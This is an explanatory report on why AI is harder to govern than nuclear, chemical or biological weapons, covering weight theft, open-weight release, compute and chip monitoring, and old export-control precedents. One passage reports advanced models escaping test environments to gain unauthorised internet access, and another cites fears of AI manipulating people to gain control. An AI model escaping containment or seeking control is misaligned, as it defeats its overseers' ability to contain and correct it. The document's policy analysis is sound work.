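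Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in 2019 to add Novichoks and some related chemicals to Schedule 1, the first expansion of the lists since the treaty was signed. The new entries, which took effect in 2020, describe whole families of chemicals, so a chemist can't avoid the controls by slightly changing one molecule. The 2024 edition of the *Handbook on Chemicals* includes 84 newly added Schedule 1 chemicals, according to the NACWC page of the same name, an Indian government source.

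The change obliges honest laboratories to declare their work on Novichoks and gives inspectors specific chemicals to look for, but it does little to stop a government from making small amounts in secret. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok in 2020, and Britain believes that Russia very probably killed him in 2024 with a different toxin, epibatidine. Members have responded with political penalties. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories in July 2026. Russia has also failed three times to win election to the Executive Council.

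### A biological treaty without inspectors

*With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) points out that the biological weapons treaty has 189 members but no independent body to check on them. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many don't. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

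The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the treaty gave them no right to visit. Firm evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

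In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have added declarations, laboratory visits and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators argued that the protocol would not expose a determined cheat, that it could weaken export controls, and that visits would endanger commercial secrets and research on defences against germ weapons. That December the United States proposed to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the members' conference broke up without agreement.

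The first American objection was largely sound, since even supporters of the protocol did not expect it to catch every violation. But the alternative was no inspections at all. As for the objection about defence research, the press revealed in September 2001 that the United States had secretly built a small germ-production plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. American officials considered the project defensive, but a foreign inspector might have disagreed.

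Members are now discussing verification again, in a working group that must report to a conference in 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), five days of negotiation remained after the group's August session. Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but were still deeply divided over exports. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports. Khotcholava's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) argues that new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel. Broader measures would reflect how far biology now reaches but also give members more to disagree about.

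### Technology, politics or military value?

Much of the difference between the treaties comes from the technology. A chemical arsenal needs tonnes of ingredients, which someone has to buy, ship and store. A bacterium that divides every half hour has more than a million descendants after ten hours, so a weight threshold like the 1 tonne set for thiodiglycol would be useless for bacteria. A cheat could start with a vial, grow a stock in a vaccine factory and sterilise the equipment afterwards, without leaving a gap in any accounts. Vaynman and Volpe's classification is consistent with this, since it places modern biotechnology but not chemistry in the dead zone.

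American industry also had more to fear from biological inspections than from chemical ones. The trade associations for drug and biotechnology companies both supported the chemical treaty in 1997, but drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. Drug companies were not the main target of chemical inspections, and a valuable microbe is itself a trade secret that an inspector could carry away in a sample.

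Technology doesn't explain why the biological treaty has no inspections at all. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had 20,000-litre fermenters that would have been hard to explain to inspectors. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw strong signs of weapons work despite their hosts' obstruction. Inspections might have missed a small secret laboratory, but they would have made a programme of that size much harder to run.

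Politics also helps explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspections and the biological weapons treaty doesn't. In 1972, when the biological treaty was signed, the Soviet Union still rejected foreign inspectors on its territory. The Soviets had accepted inspectors at missile plants by the time the chemical treaty was finished, and Iraq's gas attacks during its war with Iran had given other governments a reason to act. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because a protocol to add inspections to the biological treaty failed in 2001, when the chemical inspections were already working.

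Low military value made both bans easier to accept. Troops with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that nuclear weapons had made germ warfare redundant. That argument fits Britain and the United States, but not the Soviet Union, which had thousands of nuclear warheads and still built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Chemical weapons were also still useful to Assad, whose victims were mostly civilians without masks.

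## Which features of AI make it harder to govern than nuclear or chemical weapons?

Someone who copies an AI model has much less left to do than someone who copies the design of a nuclear bomb, because the model's weights are the finished product. Building a bomb from a stolen design still requires plutonium or enriched uranium. The first Soviet bomb followed an American design that spies had taken from Los Alamos, but Soviet engineers had to build a reactor and a reprocessing plant before they could test it in 1949.

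AI also has more uses than nuclear or chemical technology and changes faster. Private companies own most of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Some of these features hinder every agreement, while others matter only to an agreement that tries to control finished models.

### Copying a finished model

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A fast commercial connection carries 10 billion bits a second, so sending the model takes

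8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. The recipient needs suitable hardware to run it, but one server may be enough. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, can just hold a model of this size, though serving millions of users would take far more.

Developers can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had begun to do this. At a limit of one million bits a second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days, which gives security staff time to notice. A thief who compressed each weight to half a byte would need half as long but would get a slightly worse model.

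Guarding a model's weights does not protect the ideas behind them. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI project with the security of Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) includes his study in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

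Limits on outgoing data also depend on the owner wanting to keep the weights in. A government hiding a model from treaty inspectors would have the owner's help, and someone could carry the file out on a portable drive. Copying is therefore a much bigger obstacle to disarmament, in which inspectors must be sure that no copy survives, than to an agreement to keep weights away from terrorists. Under such an agreement, each government already has a reason to guard its own models.

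### Why nobody can take back published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people store copies on their own computers, and deleting the original file does not remove them. Limited sharing can have the same result. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove those on private machines.

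A company that keeps its model's weights private can block an abusive user or fix a dangerous fault for everyone at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on dangerous data removes common safeguards easily and cheaply, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Two experts quoted in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a capability.

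How much this matters for a treaty depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged about three months. Its 2024 estimate was around a year, but it used different measures, so the two are not directly comparable. Both estimates predate the models of 2026 and rely on standard tests, which developers may train their models to pass. If three months is roughly right, a rule that restrained only closed models would give governments very little extra time.

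Some of the danger from a published AI model fades over time. If the model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders can use it to find and repair them. But if it can guide someone through making a pathogen, it will still be able to do so after better models appear. Governments need to prevent that harm before publication, when they can still require tests or forbid release.

### The attempt to restrict encryption

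Governments have tried to stop software from spreading before. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and a company that wanted to sell it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. Companies could easily export only weak versions, usually with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers at once. The 128-bit keys that Americans could buy at home had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values.

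Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and it was soon circulating in other countries. Federal investigators examined for three years whether he had broken export law, then dropped the case. In 1997 supporters took the source code of a later version to Europe in printed books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption software, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

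American courts disagreed about whether the government could restrict code. The State Department had allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not of a disk containing code printed in it, and in 1996 a federal judge upheld the distinction. In May 1999 an appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, holding that source code is a form of speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never reheard it because the rules changed first. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. It agreed that the constitution protects source code but did not strike down the controls.

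In January 2000, the Clinton administration relaxed the restrictions on exporting encryption because of pressure from software companies that were losing foreign customers, not because of a final court judgment. Companies could then export consumer products of any strength to most countries after one government review, and people could post source code online if they notified the government.

Some controls remain under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Its lists still include encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, but they exempt mass-market products and software already in the public domain. The lists mainly affect specialised equipment, including systems for breaking codes. Since 2013 they have also covered some tools for producing and controlling software that breaks into computers. The arrangement is not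 a treaty, each member decides which exports to license, and China is not a member.

The exemption for public software exists because nobody can recall software once it is public. An American rule of January 2025 made the same exception for AI. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

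Model weights are easier to control than encryption was in one respect. The mathematics of encryption was in academic journals, and a skilled programmer could write a good program at home, so withholding American products did not keep the capability from anyone for long. Nobody can write a trillion weights by hand or rebuild them from a textbook. If the few developers of a leading model keep its weights secure, outsiders have to train their own, at far greater expense than Zimmermann faced. The court rulings on encryption may also not apply to weights, because the judges relied on programmers reading source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads weights that way.

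The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers discovered that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them. A rule that deliberately weakened civilian AI products could likewise leave honest users less protected long after the reason for the rule had gone.

### One model for a hospital and an army

A hospital can use a model to summarise patients' notes, and an intelligence agency can use the same model to summarise intercepted messages. The two uses differ only in the instructions, the data and the equipment connected to the model, all of which the owner can change in minutes. Examining the model's weights wouldn't show what it is being used for, because even the developers only partly understand what those numbers do.

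Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, thinks three problems rule out a comprehensive treaty on AI development. One is verification, mainly because AI is hard to detect. Nuclear weapons are the easiest to detect, because they need large plants and specialised materials. Biological weapons are harder, but companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, large trials on people or animals are hard to conceal, and a government might reveal a planned attack by vaccinating its own population first. AI is the hardest, he argues, because work on a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks from outside like weather forecasting.

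Koonin writes about the frontier of AI development, but most of his evidence comes from well below it. His examples include a 70-billion-parameter model and a model that a person could train in a bedroom with a credit card, and neither is a frontier system. Training a leading model from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars and buildings that satellites can see. His scale applies much better to copying and adapting finished models. Partial detectability has also done little so far to help govern biological weapons, since the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

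Koonin supports a few narrow agreements covering weapons that kill without meaningful human control, the use of AI to design biological or chemical weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces. He says that such rules would be easier to verify, but this is doubtful at least for the rule on biological and chemical weapons, because a laboratory that uses a model to design a pathogen looks no different from one that uses it to design a vaccine. States would find the rules easier to accept mainly because they would give up so little. His template, an international requirement to screen DNA orders, checks a physical product and not the model, and he warns that AI could design dangerous sequences that the screening databases don't recognise.

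Koonin's beneficial applications problem is that a broader limit would make states give up useful applications of AI. The chemical weapons treaty let factories keep using phosgene to make plastics, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let its members keep nuclear power. A limit on model capabilities has no equivalent exemption, because it also restricts the models that search for drugs or improve weather forecasts. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to oppose such a limit, and doubts that any government could resist them for long.

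Koonin does not distinguish between the benefits of existing models and those of future ones. A cap on new frontier models would let hospitals keep using current ones. It could also allow specialised systems such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only a small fraction of the compute used for a leading general-purpose model. People would lose later improvements, and that loss could be very large. But nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited, so the loss may provoke less opposition than he expects.

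His self-interest problem is that states keep agreements while compliance is easy and break them when it becomes burdensome. He cites climate treaties as an example and argues that AI would be worse because falling behind could weaken a country militarily. He adds that open societies would visibly comply while closed ones might not. The record in arms control is more mixed. The chemical treaty's members spent decades and large sums destroying their declared stockpiles, although Syria cheated. But those weapons had lost much of their military value, and nobody claims that about AI.

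### Private companies

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have controlled them ever since. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article describes AI as comparatively decentralised, spread across the private sector rather than confined to a few wealthy states. War on the Rocks emphasises the opposite danger, that the heads of a few companies decide alone whether to release models that could harm millions of people. Both descriptions are accurate, because only a few companies build the most capable models and many others follow close behind.

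Koonin doubts that governments can supervise AI developers as they supervise banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its models. But either would be harder for a frontier developer than Koonin suggests. It needs data centres, electricity and scarce chips, which few countries can supply, and publishing its best model would give away its main product.

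The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspectors can work in private factories. But chemical companies such as Monsanto did not sell nerve gas, so the ban required them to file paperwork and disclose some secrets without giving up any products. A cap on AI would restrict what AI companies sell. Private ownership is therefore a greater obstacle to caps than to safety tests or incident reports.

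### Rules that go out of date

Kritski and Almeida (2026) point out in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that AI capabilities are hard to measure and change extremely fast. International institutions have usually been slow: the IAEA took six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme to approve the Additional Protocol. In 2020, six years before their paper, OpenAI's GPT-3 got fewer than a third of two-digit multiplications right. By September 2026, according to Minval, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

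Negotiators can write treaties that adapt. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion covered Novichoks long before the treaty listed them. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits for every member without a new round of ratification. An AI agreement could let a technical body revise its compute threshold each year, which it would need to do as algorithms improve. But a powerful state might refuse to let others change its obligations.

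### Disagreement about the danger

In 2023, hundreds of prominent AI figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* objects that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* describes a similar division. Computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that an AI system with almost any goal would find power useful and might manipulate people into giving it control, while other experts see little hard evidence of a threat to human existence and worry more about infrastructure failures.

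Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche argued in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026 that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. In the Russian translation published by Minval, they write that recent AI escapes from test environments are unlikely to sustain political pressure for oversight, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale harm.

Hiroshima did not quickly lead to agreement on nuclear weapons either. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. One work that Hatz reviews attributes the treaty to the superpowers' shared vulnerability and their common interest in keeping the bomb from others. Having a common interest may matter more to governments than agreeing on how great the danger is. For example, two states that disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI can still both want to keep terrorists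 from using it to make a pathogen.

Panda and LaRoche also think that admirers of nuclear governance give treaties too much credit. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb within a decade, and only nine have it now. But South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland were deterred by the cost, and Israeli air strikes destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb enough to get it. These cases show that inspections rarely stop a determined government. Inspections can still be useful, though, because other governments learned where to apply pressure from findings such as those in North Korea in 1992.

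In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. The two tasks overlap because a government cannot promise other states that its companies will follow rules it has no power to enforce.

### An "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2023 that an international authority inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. The authority would not regulate models below a set threshold, so its rules would not cover most civilian uses. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a guide. His colleague Haydn Belfield has suggested an arrangement closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only states with adequate domestic regulation could hold powerful chips.

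*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, whose authors include the political scientist Michael Horowitz, rejects using non-proliferation to govern AI, partly because AI has so many uses. The article also argues that non-proliferation works like an export cartel, which must control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere, and AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones into China, and competitors may learn to make their own. Finally, the article argues that a single crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

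That last difference could make an AI agreement easier. If a slightly better model gives only a slight advantage, a small violation matters little and the parties can tolerate imperfect verification. The argument fails if some future system would give its owner a lasting lead, a possibility the article acknowledges but considers unproven.

The article suggests that bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, are better models for AI governance. Airlines have a strong reason to follow these standards because they want to land in other countries. But the aviation treaty does not cover military aircraft, and similar standards for AI would probably not cover secret military projects either.

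Hatz finds that most of the works she reviews describe serious limits to an "IAEA for AI", and that several propose combining functions from different institutions. She argues that the nuclear comparison remains useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows past mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious proposals thinkable. Her selection favours this conclusion, since she excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Still, her point helps to narrow the dispute to inspection. An agency could set standards, share research and help poorer countries without counting models, and would need a substitute for nuclear material only for its inspections.

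### Which agreements each feature obstructs

Agreements that depend on controlling finished models are hard to enforce because the models can be copied. States could still limit training before there is a model to copy, require tests before release, or warn each other of accidents.

AI's breadth of use creates problems for a wider range of rules. Rules that ban military use of a model but permit civilian use do not work, because the same model can serve both purposes. Any cap on capability, including a cap on training, also sacrifices more civilian benefits. Breadth of use has little effect on exchanges of scientific findings.

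Private ownership, rapid change and disagreement about the danger affect every agreement to some degree, even one that only sets up a channel for reporting incidents. AI's intangibility causes none of these problems, and domestic law or regular revision of the agreements could ease some of them.

The table lists the training of a leading model separately from the finished model because training has more in common with nuclear technology, and the finished model with biology.

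| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Training a leading AI model | A finished AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a cheat needs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Tonnes of ingredients for an arsenal | A starter culture and common equipment | Tens of thousands of chips and a large electricity supply | The weights and at least one suitable server |
| Ease of copying | Designs copy easily, material does not | Recipes copy easily, chemicals do not | Microbes multiply by themselves | Methods leak, chips do not copy | Minutes over a fast connection |
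| What inspectors could measure | Mass of material, to about 1% at a large reprocessing plant | Quantities of chemicals | Little, because small samples grow quickly | Chips and electricity at known sites | Nothing that reveals the number of copies |
| Civilian uses | Electricity, medicine, research | Plastics, pesticides, ink and many others | Medicine, farming, food | Most of the economy | Most of the economy |
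| Main owners | Governments and regulated companies | Private companies | Companies, universities and governments | Private companies | Private companies, or anyone after publication |
| Reversing the spread | Possible if authorities recover the material | Possible if owners destroy their stocks | Very hard once a contagious microbe spreads | Possible if operators switch off the chips | Impossible after publication |
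| International inspectors | IAEA | OPCW | None | None | None |

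## Can rules on chips and data centres stand in for rules on models?

Inspectors cannot count the copies of a model, but developers train the leading models on tens of thousands of chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Many proposals would therefore limit computing power instead of the models. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that this can work only if training an advanced model requires a cluster large enough for authorities to monitor, and if any model trained below the limit is harmless. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the race towards superhuman AI. He expects both conditions to become harder to meet.

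### Who makes the chips

American companies, chiefly Nvidia and Google, design most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Governments could therefore track nearly all new advanced chips by watching a few factories. The main exception is China, where Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC makes them. SMIC works without ASML's most advanced machines because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell them in China.

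Taiwan's part in the chip supply chain is diplomatically awkward because China claims the island and most states don't recognise its government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

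Analysts compare AI chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", named after a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts sales up to the end of 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. The old ones will soon be a small share of the total, but they will remain dangerous if a single project can gather enough of them.

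### From chips to operations

The number of operations in a training run depends on how many chips it uses, their speed, how busy they are and how long they run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that 10,000 of them achieve 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

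This is three times the 10²⁵ operations above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so this would be less than a third of what they use.

This sum also depends on how operations are counted. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer could double the operations in a run by using 8-bit numbers. MIRI's draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

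Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The 10,000 chips would need about 13 megawatts (MW), and cooling and electrical losses would bring the site to between 15 and 18 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, at about 1,037 MW for the computing hardware alone, compared with the 800 MW or so that the city of San Diego uses on average. If New Carlisle contained only H100s, it could complete the 90-day run in just over a day. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW, while Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 MW in Wisconsin in 2028.

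Epoch finds these data centres using satellite photographs, building permits and company announcements. It often infers a site's capacity from the visible cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. From the capacity and the type of chip, an observer can calculate the most computing a site could do in a month. This figure is an upper limit, much like the ten warheads that START counted for every SS-18 missile.

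The observer can't tell how much of that capacity is in use, or for what. A data centre looks the same from above whether it is training one enormous model, training dozens of small ones, or answering questions from the public. Power use over time might give some clues, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it a poor way to classify the work if a government is trying to deceive the observer.

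Outsiders may also miss smaller sites. Epoch mostly tracks data centres that will reach 100 MW, but a run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days would need only about 32,000 H100s, drawing 41 MW. Epoch's survey covers about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity, though it is unlikely to have missed many sites larger than the ones it lists. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. According to MIRI's draft, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, and agencies could probably find one with 10,000. The draft leaves open whether they could find one with 1,000, and predicts that the search would become quite difficult below 100.

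### Repeating an old result with less compute

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability, because their algorithms and data improve. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a result that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take

10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 4 × 10²³

in three years. If it falls sixfold, the result will take about 5 × 10²². The table converts these figures into hardware, assuming H100s that achieve 40% of their top speed.

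| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after three years | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 400 chips for 90 days |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 120 chips for 90 days |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² | 15 chips for 90 days |
| 10-fold | 10²² | 3 chips for 90 days |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 chip for about 2 days |

Today the same run would occupy about 3,200 chips for 90 days. In three years, a government would be looking for a room full of servers if the number of chips needed fell by a factor of three each year, but for only two servers if it fell by a factor of six.

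Researchers don't know which row is right. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares the main estimates. A 2024 study found a threefold yearly fall, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a sixfold fall by its main method and tenfold by comparing models directly, while *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, although Epoch reports the author's overall guess as 20-fold. Epoch's writer guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and 50-fold, and says his answer might change from day to day.

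The uncertainty is so large partly because companies seldom disclose how much compute they used. Researchers must also compare models of equal ability released at different times, and a few unusual pairs can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, training efficiency would improve by an implausible factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Test scores can also overstate progress.

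A cap on the size of training runs might itself slow efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, had a larger advantage over an older design, the LSTM, in larger runs. It was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits also grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the measured gains would have been much smaller if training runs had not been growing. A cap would stop that growth and might therefore stop part of the yearly improvement.

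However, the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolated from there to 10²³. They also did not measure improvements in data, which Epoch thinks may account for much of the progress. Negotiators would be unwise to rely on efficiency gains slowing once a treaty takes effect.

### What a training limit leaves out

A model can also become more capable after its main training run. A limit on training compute does not count the extra compute that "reasoning" models use for each answer. Epoch estimates that early reasoning methods improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. Barnett sees some consolation for governments, because a model that needs a great deal of compute to become dangerous in use may only be able to get it from large sites that are already monitored.

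Further training of existing models is harder to prevent. MIRI's draft counts between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. A developer who starts from one of these models doesn't have to repeat the original training. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for additional training of models that predate the treaty. That limit prevents large modifications, but the owner of a few chips could still make small ones in private.

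Distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger one, lowers the compute requirement further. In an early example that Epoch describes, a distilled language model kept 97% of the original's abilities and needed about 3% of the computing. The usual way of counting compute ignores what went into the stronger model. This matters under a cap that leaves existing models in use, because developers could distil new models from any of them.

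Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Connections between sites are much slower than those inside one building, so researchers are looking for ways to train with less communication. Leading companies publish some of this work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of about 5,000 chips might be combined to complete a large run. An agreement that covered only the biggest buildings would then fail, even if inspectors had found all of them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for the data traffic between sites. Each measure extends monitoring to more people who are not involved in frontier AI.

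Smuggled chips are a problem even when they are a small share of the total. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is less than 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. But if all 140,000 were as fast as an H100 and belonged to one project, they could perform more than 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. In practice, smuggled chips go to many buyers, who would have to gather them in one place or connect them over long distances. A treaty would also change the incentives. China never accepted the American controls it evades, but under a treaty its government would have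 promised to help find smuggled chips. The United States would still need evidence that it was doing so.

### The supercomputer precedent

American officials have used computing power as a stand-in for danger before. During the 1990s the United States required licences to export fast computers to countries that might use them for weapons work. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they could calculate from a machine's design. A US House select committee concluded that a computer of 2,000 MTOPS could help design nuclear warheads, although a designer could manage without one.

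From January 1996, US export rules divided countries into four tiers. In the third tier, 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, military buyers needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, a lower limit than for civilian buyers. Ordinary computers soon exceeded that limit, and in 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, by boasting that the government classed it as a weapon. In January 2002 the limit for countries such as China, India and Russia rose from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, which audits for Congress. The limit for military buyers had risen 95-fold in six years, slightly more than doubling each year on average. From December 2003, companies could ship computers up to 190,000 MTOPS without a licence to every country not under embargo or sanctions, according to *High Performance Computer Update*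 (2003).

The administration defended the 2002 increase mainly by pointing to the market. Officials expected machines with 32 ordinary Intel processors to become common that year (IT World Canada's *GAO*). They also argued that foreign companies would supply such machines if American ones did not, and that buyers could link many small computers into one powerful system. The Commerce Department had already promised to review the limits every six months to avoid restricting mass-market products (*High Performance Computers* (2001)). The law required the president to justify each increase to Congress, and GAO found the justifications for 2001 and 2002 inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) says that officials had not assessed all the militarily significant uses of the newly permitted machines.

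GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) also called the whole system ineffective because it controlled individual machines, and a country could instead buy many slower computers and connect them. Later GAO testimony described MTOPS as "outdated and invalid". The measure gave a theoretical speed, which might differ greatly from a computer's performance on a real problem.

In 2006 the US government replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives extra weight to the kind of processor used in specialised supercomputers. That suited physics simulations, but AI chips get most of their speed from calculations on much shorter numbers. When the government began to restrict AI chips in 2022, it needed another measure, which combined a chip's speed with how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then designed a version for China with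 slower connections, and a year later the government dropped the connection test and tightened the rest of the rule.

The supercomputer rules show that commercial pressure can raise a threshold even when the danger behind it hasn't changed. A warhead calculation that needed 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 needed no more in 2002, but the limit rose because the machines had become common. Companies that want to sell better products would also push for a higher AI threshold, but to keep covering the same danger, that threshold would have to fall as efficiency improved.

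In other respects, an AI agreement has advantages over the old export controls on computers. In 2000, several countries made ordinary computers and anyone could link them together, whereas a frontier training run needs specialised chips from a few factories. A treaty could also count all the operations in a run, however many machines performed them, which would have closed the gap that GAO identified. Export controls only kept computers from foreigners, while a treaty would bind the countries that make the chips.

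### What should an agreement count?

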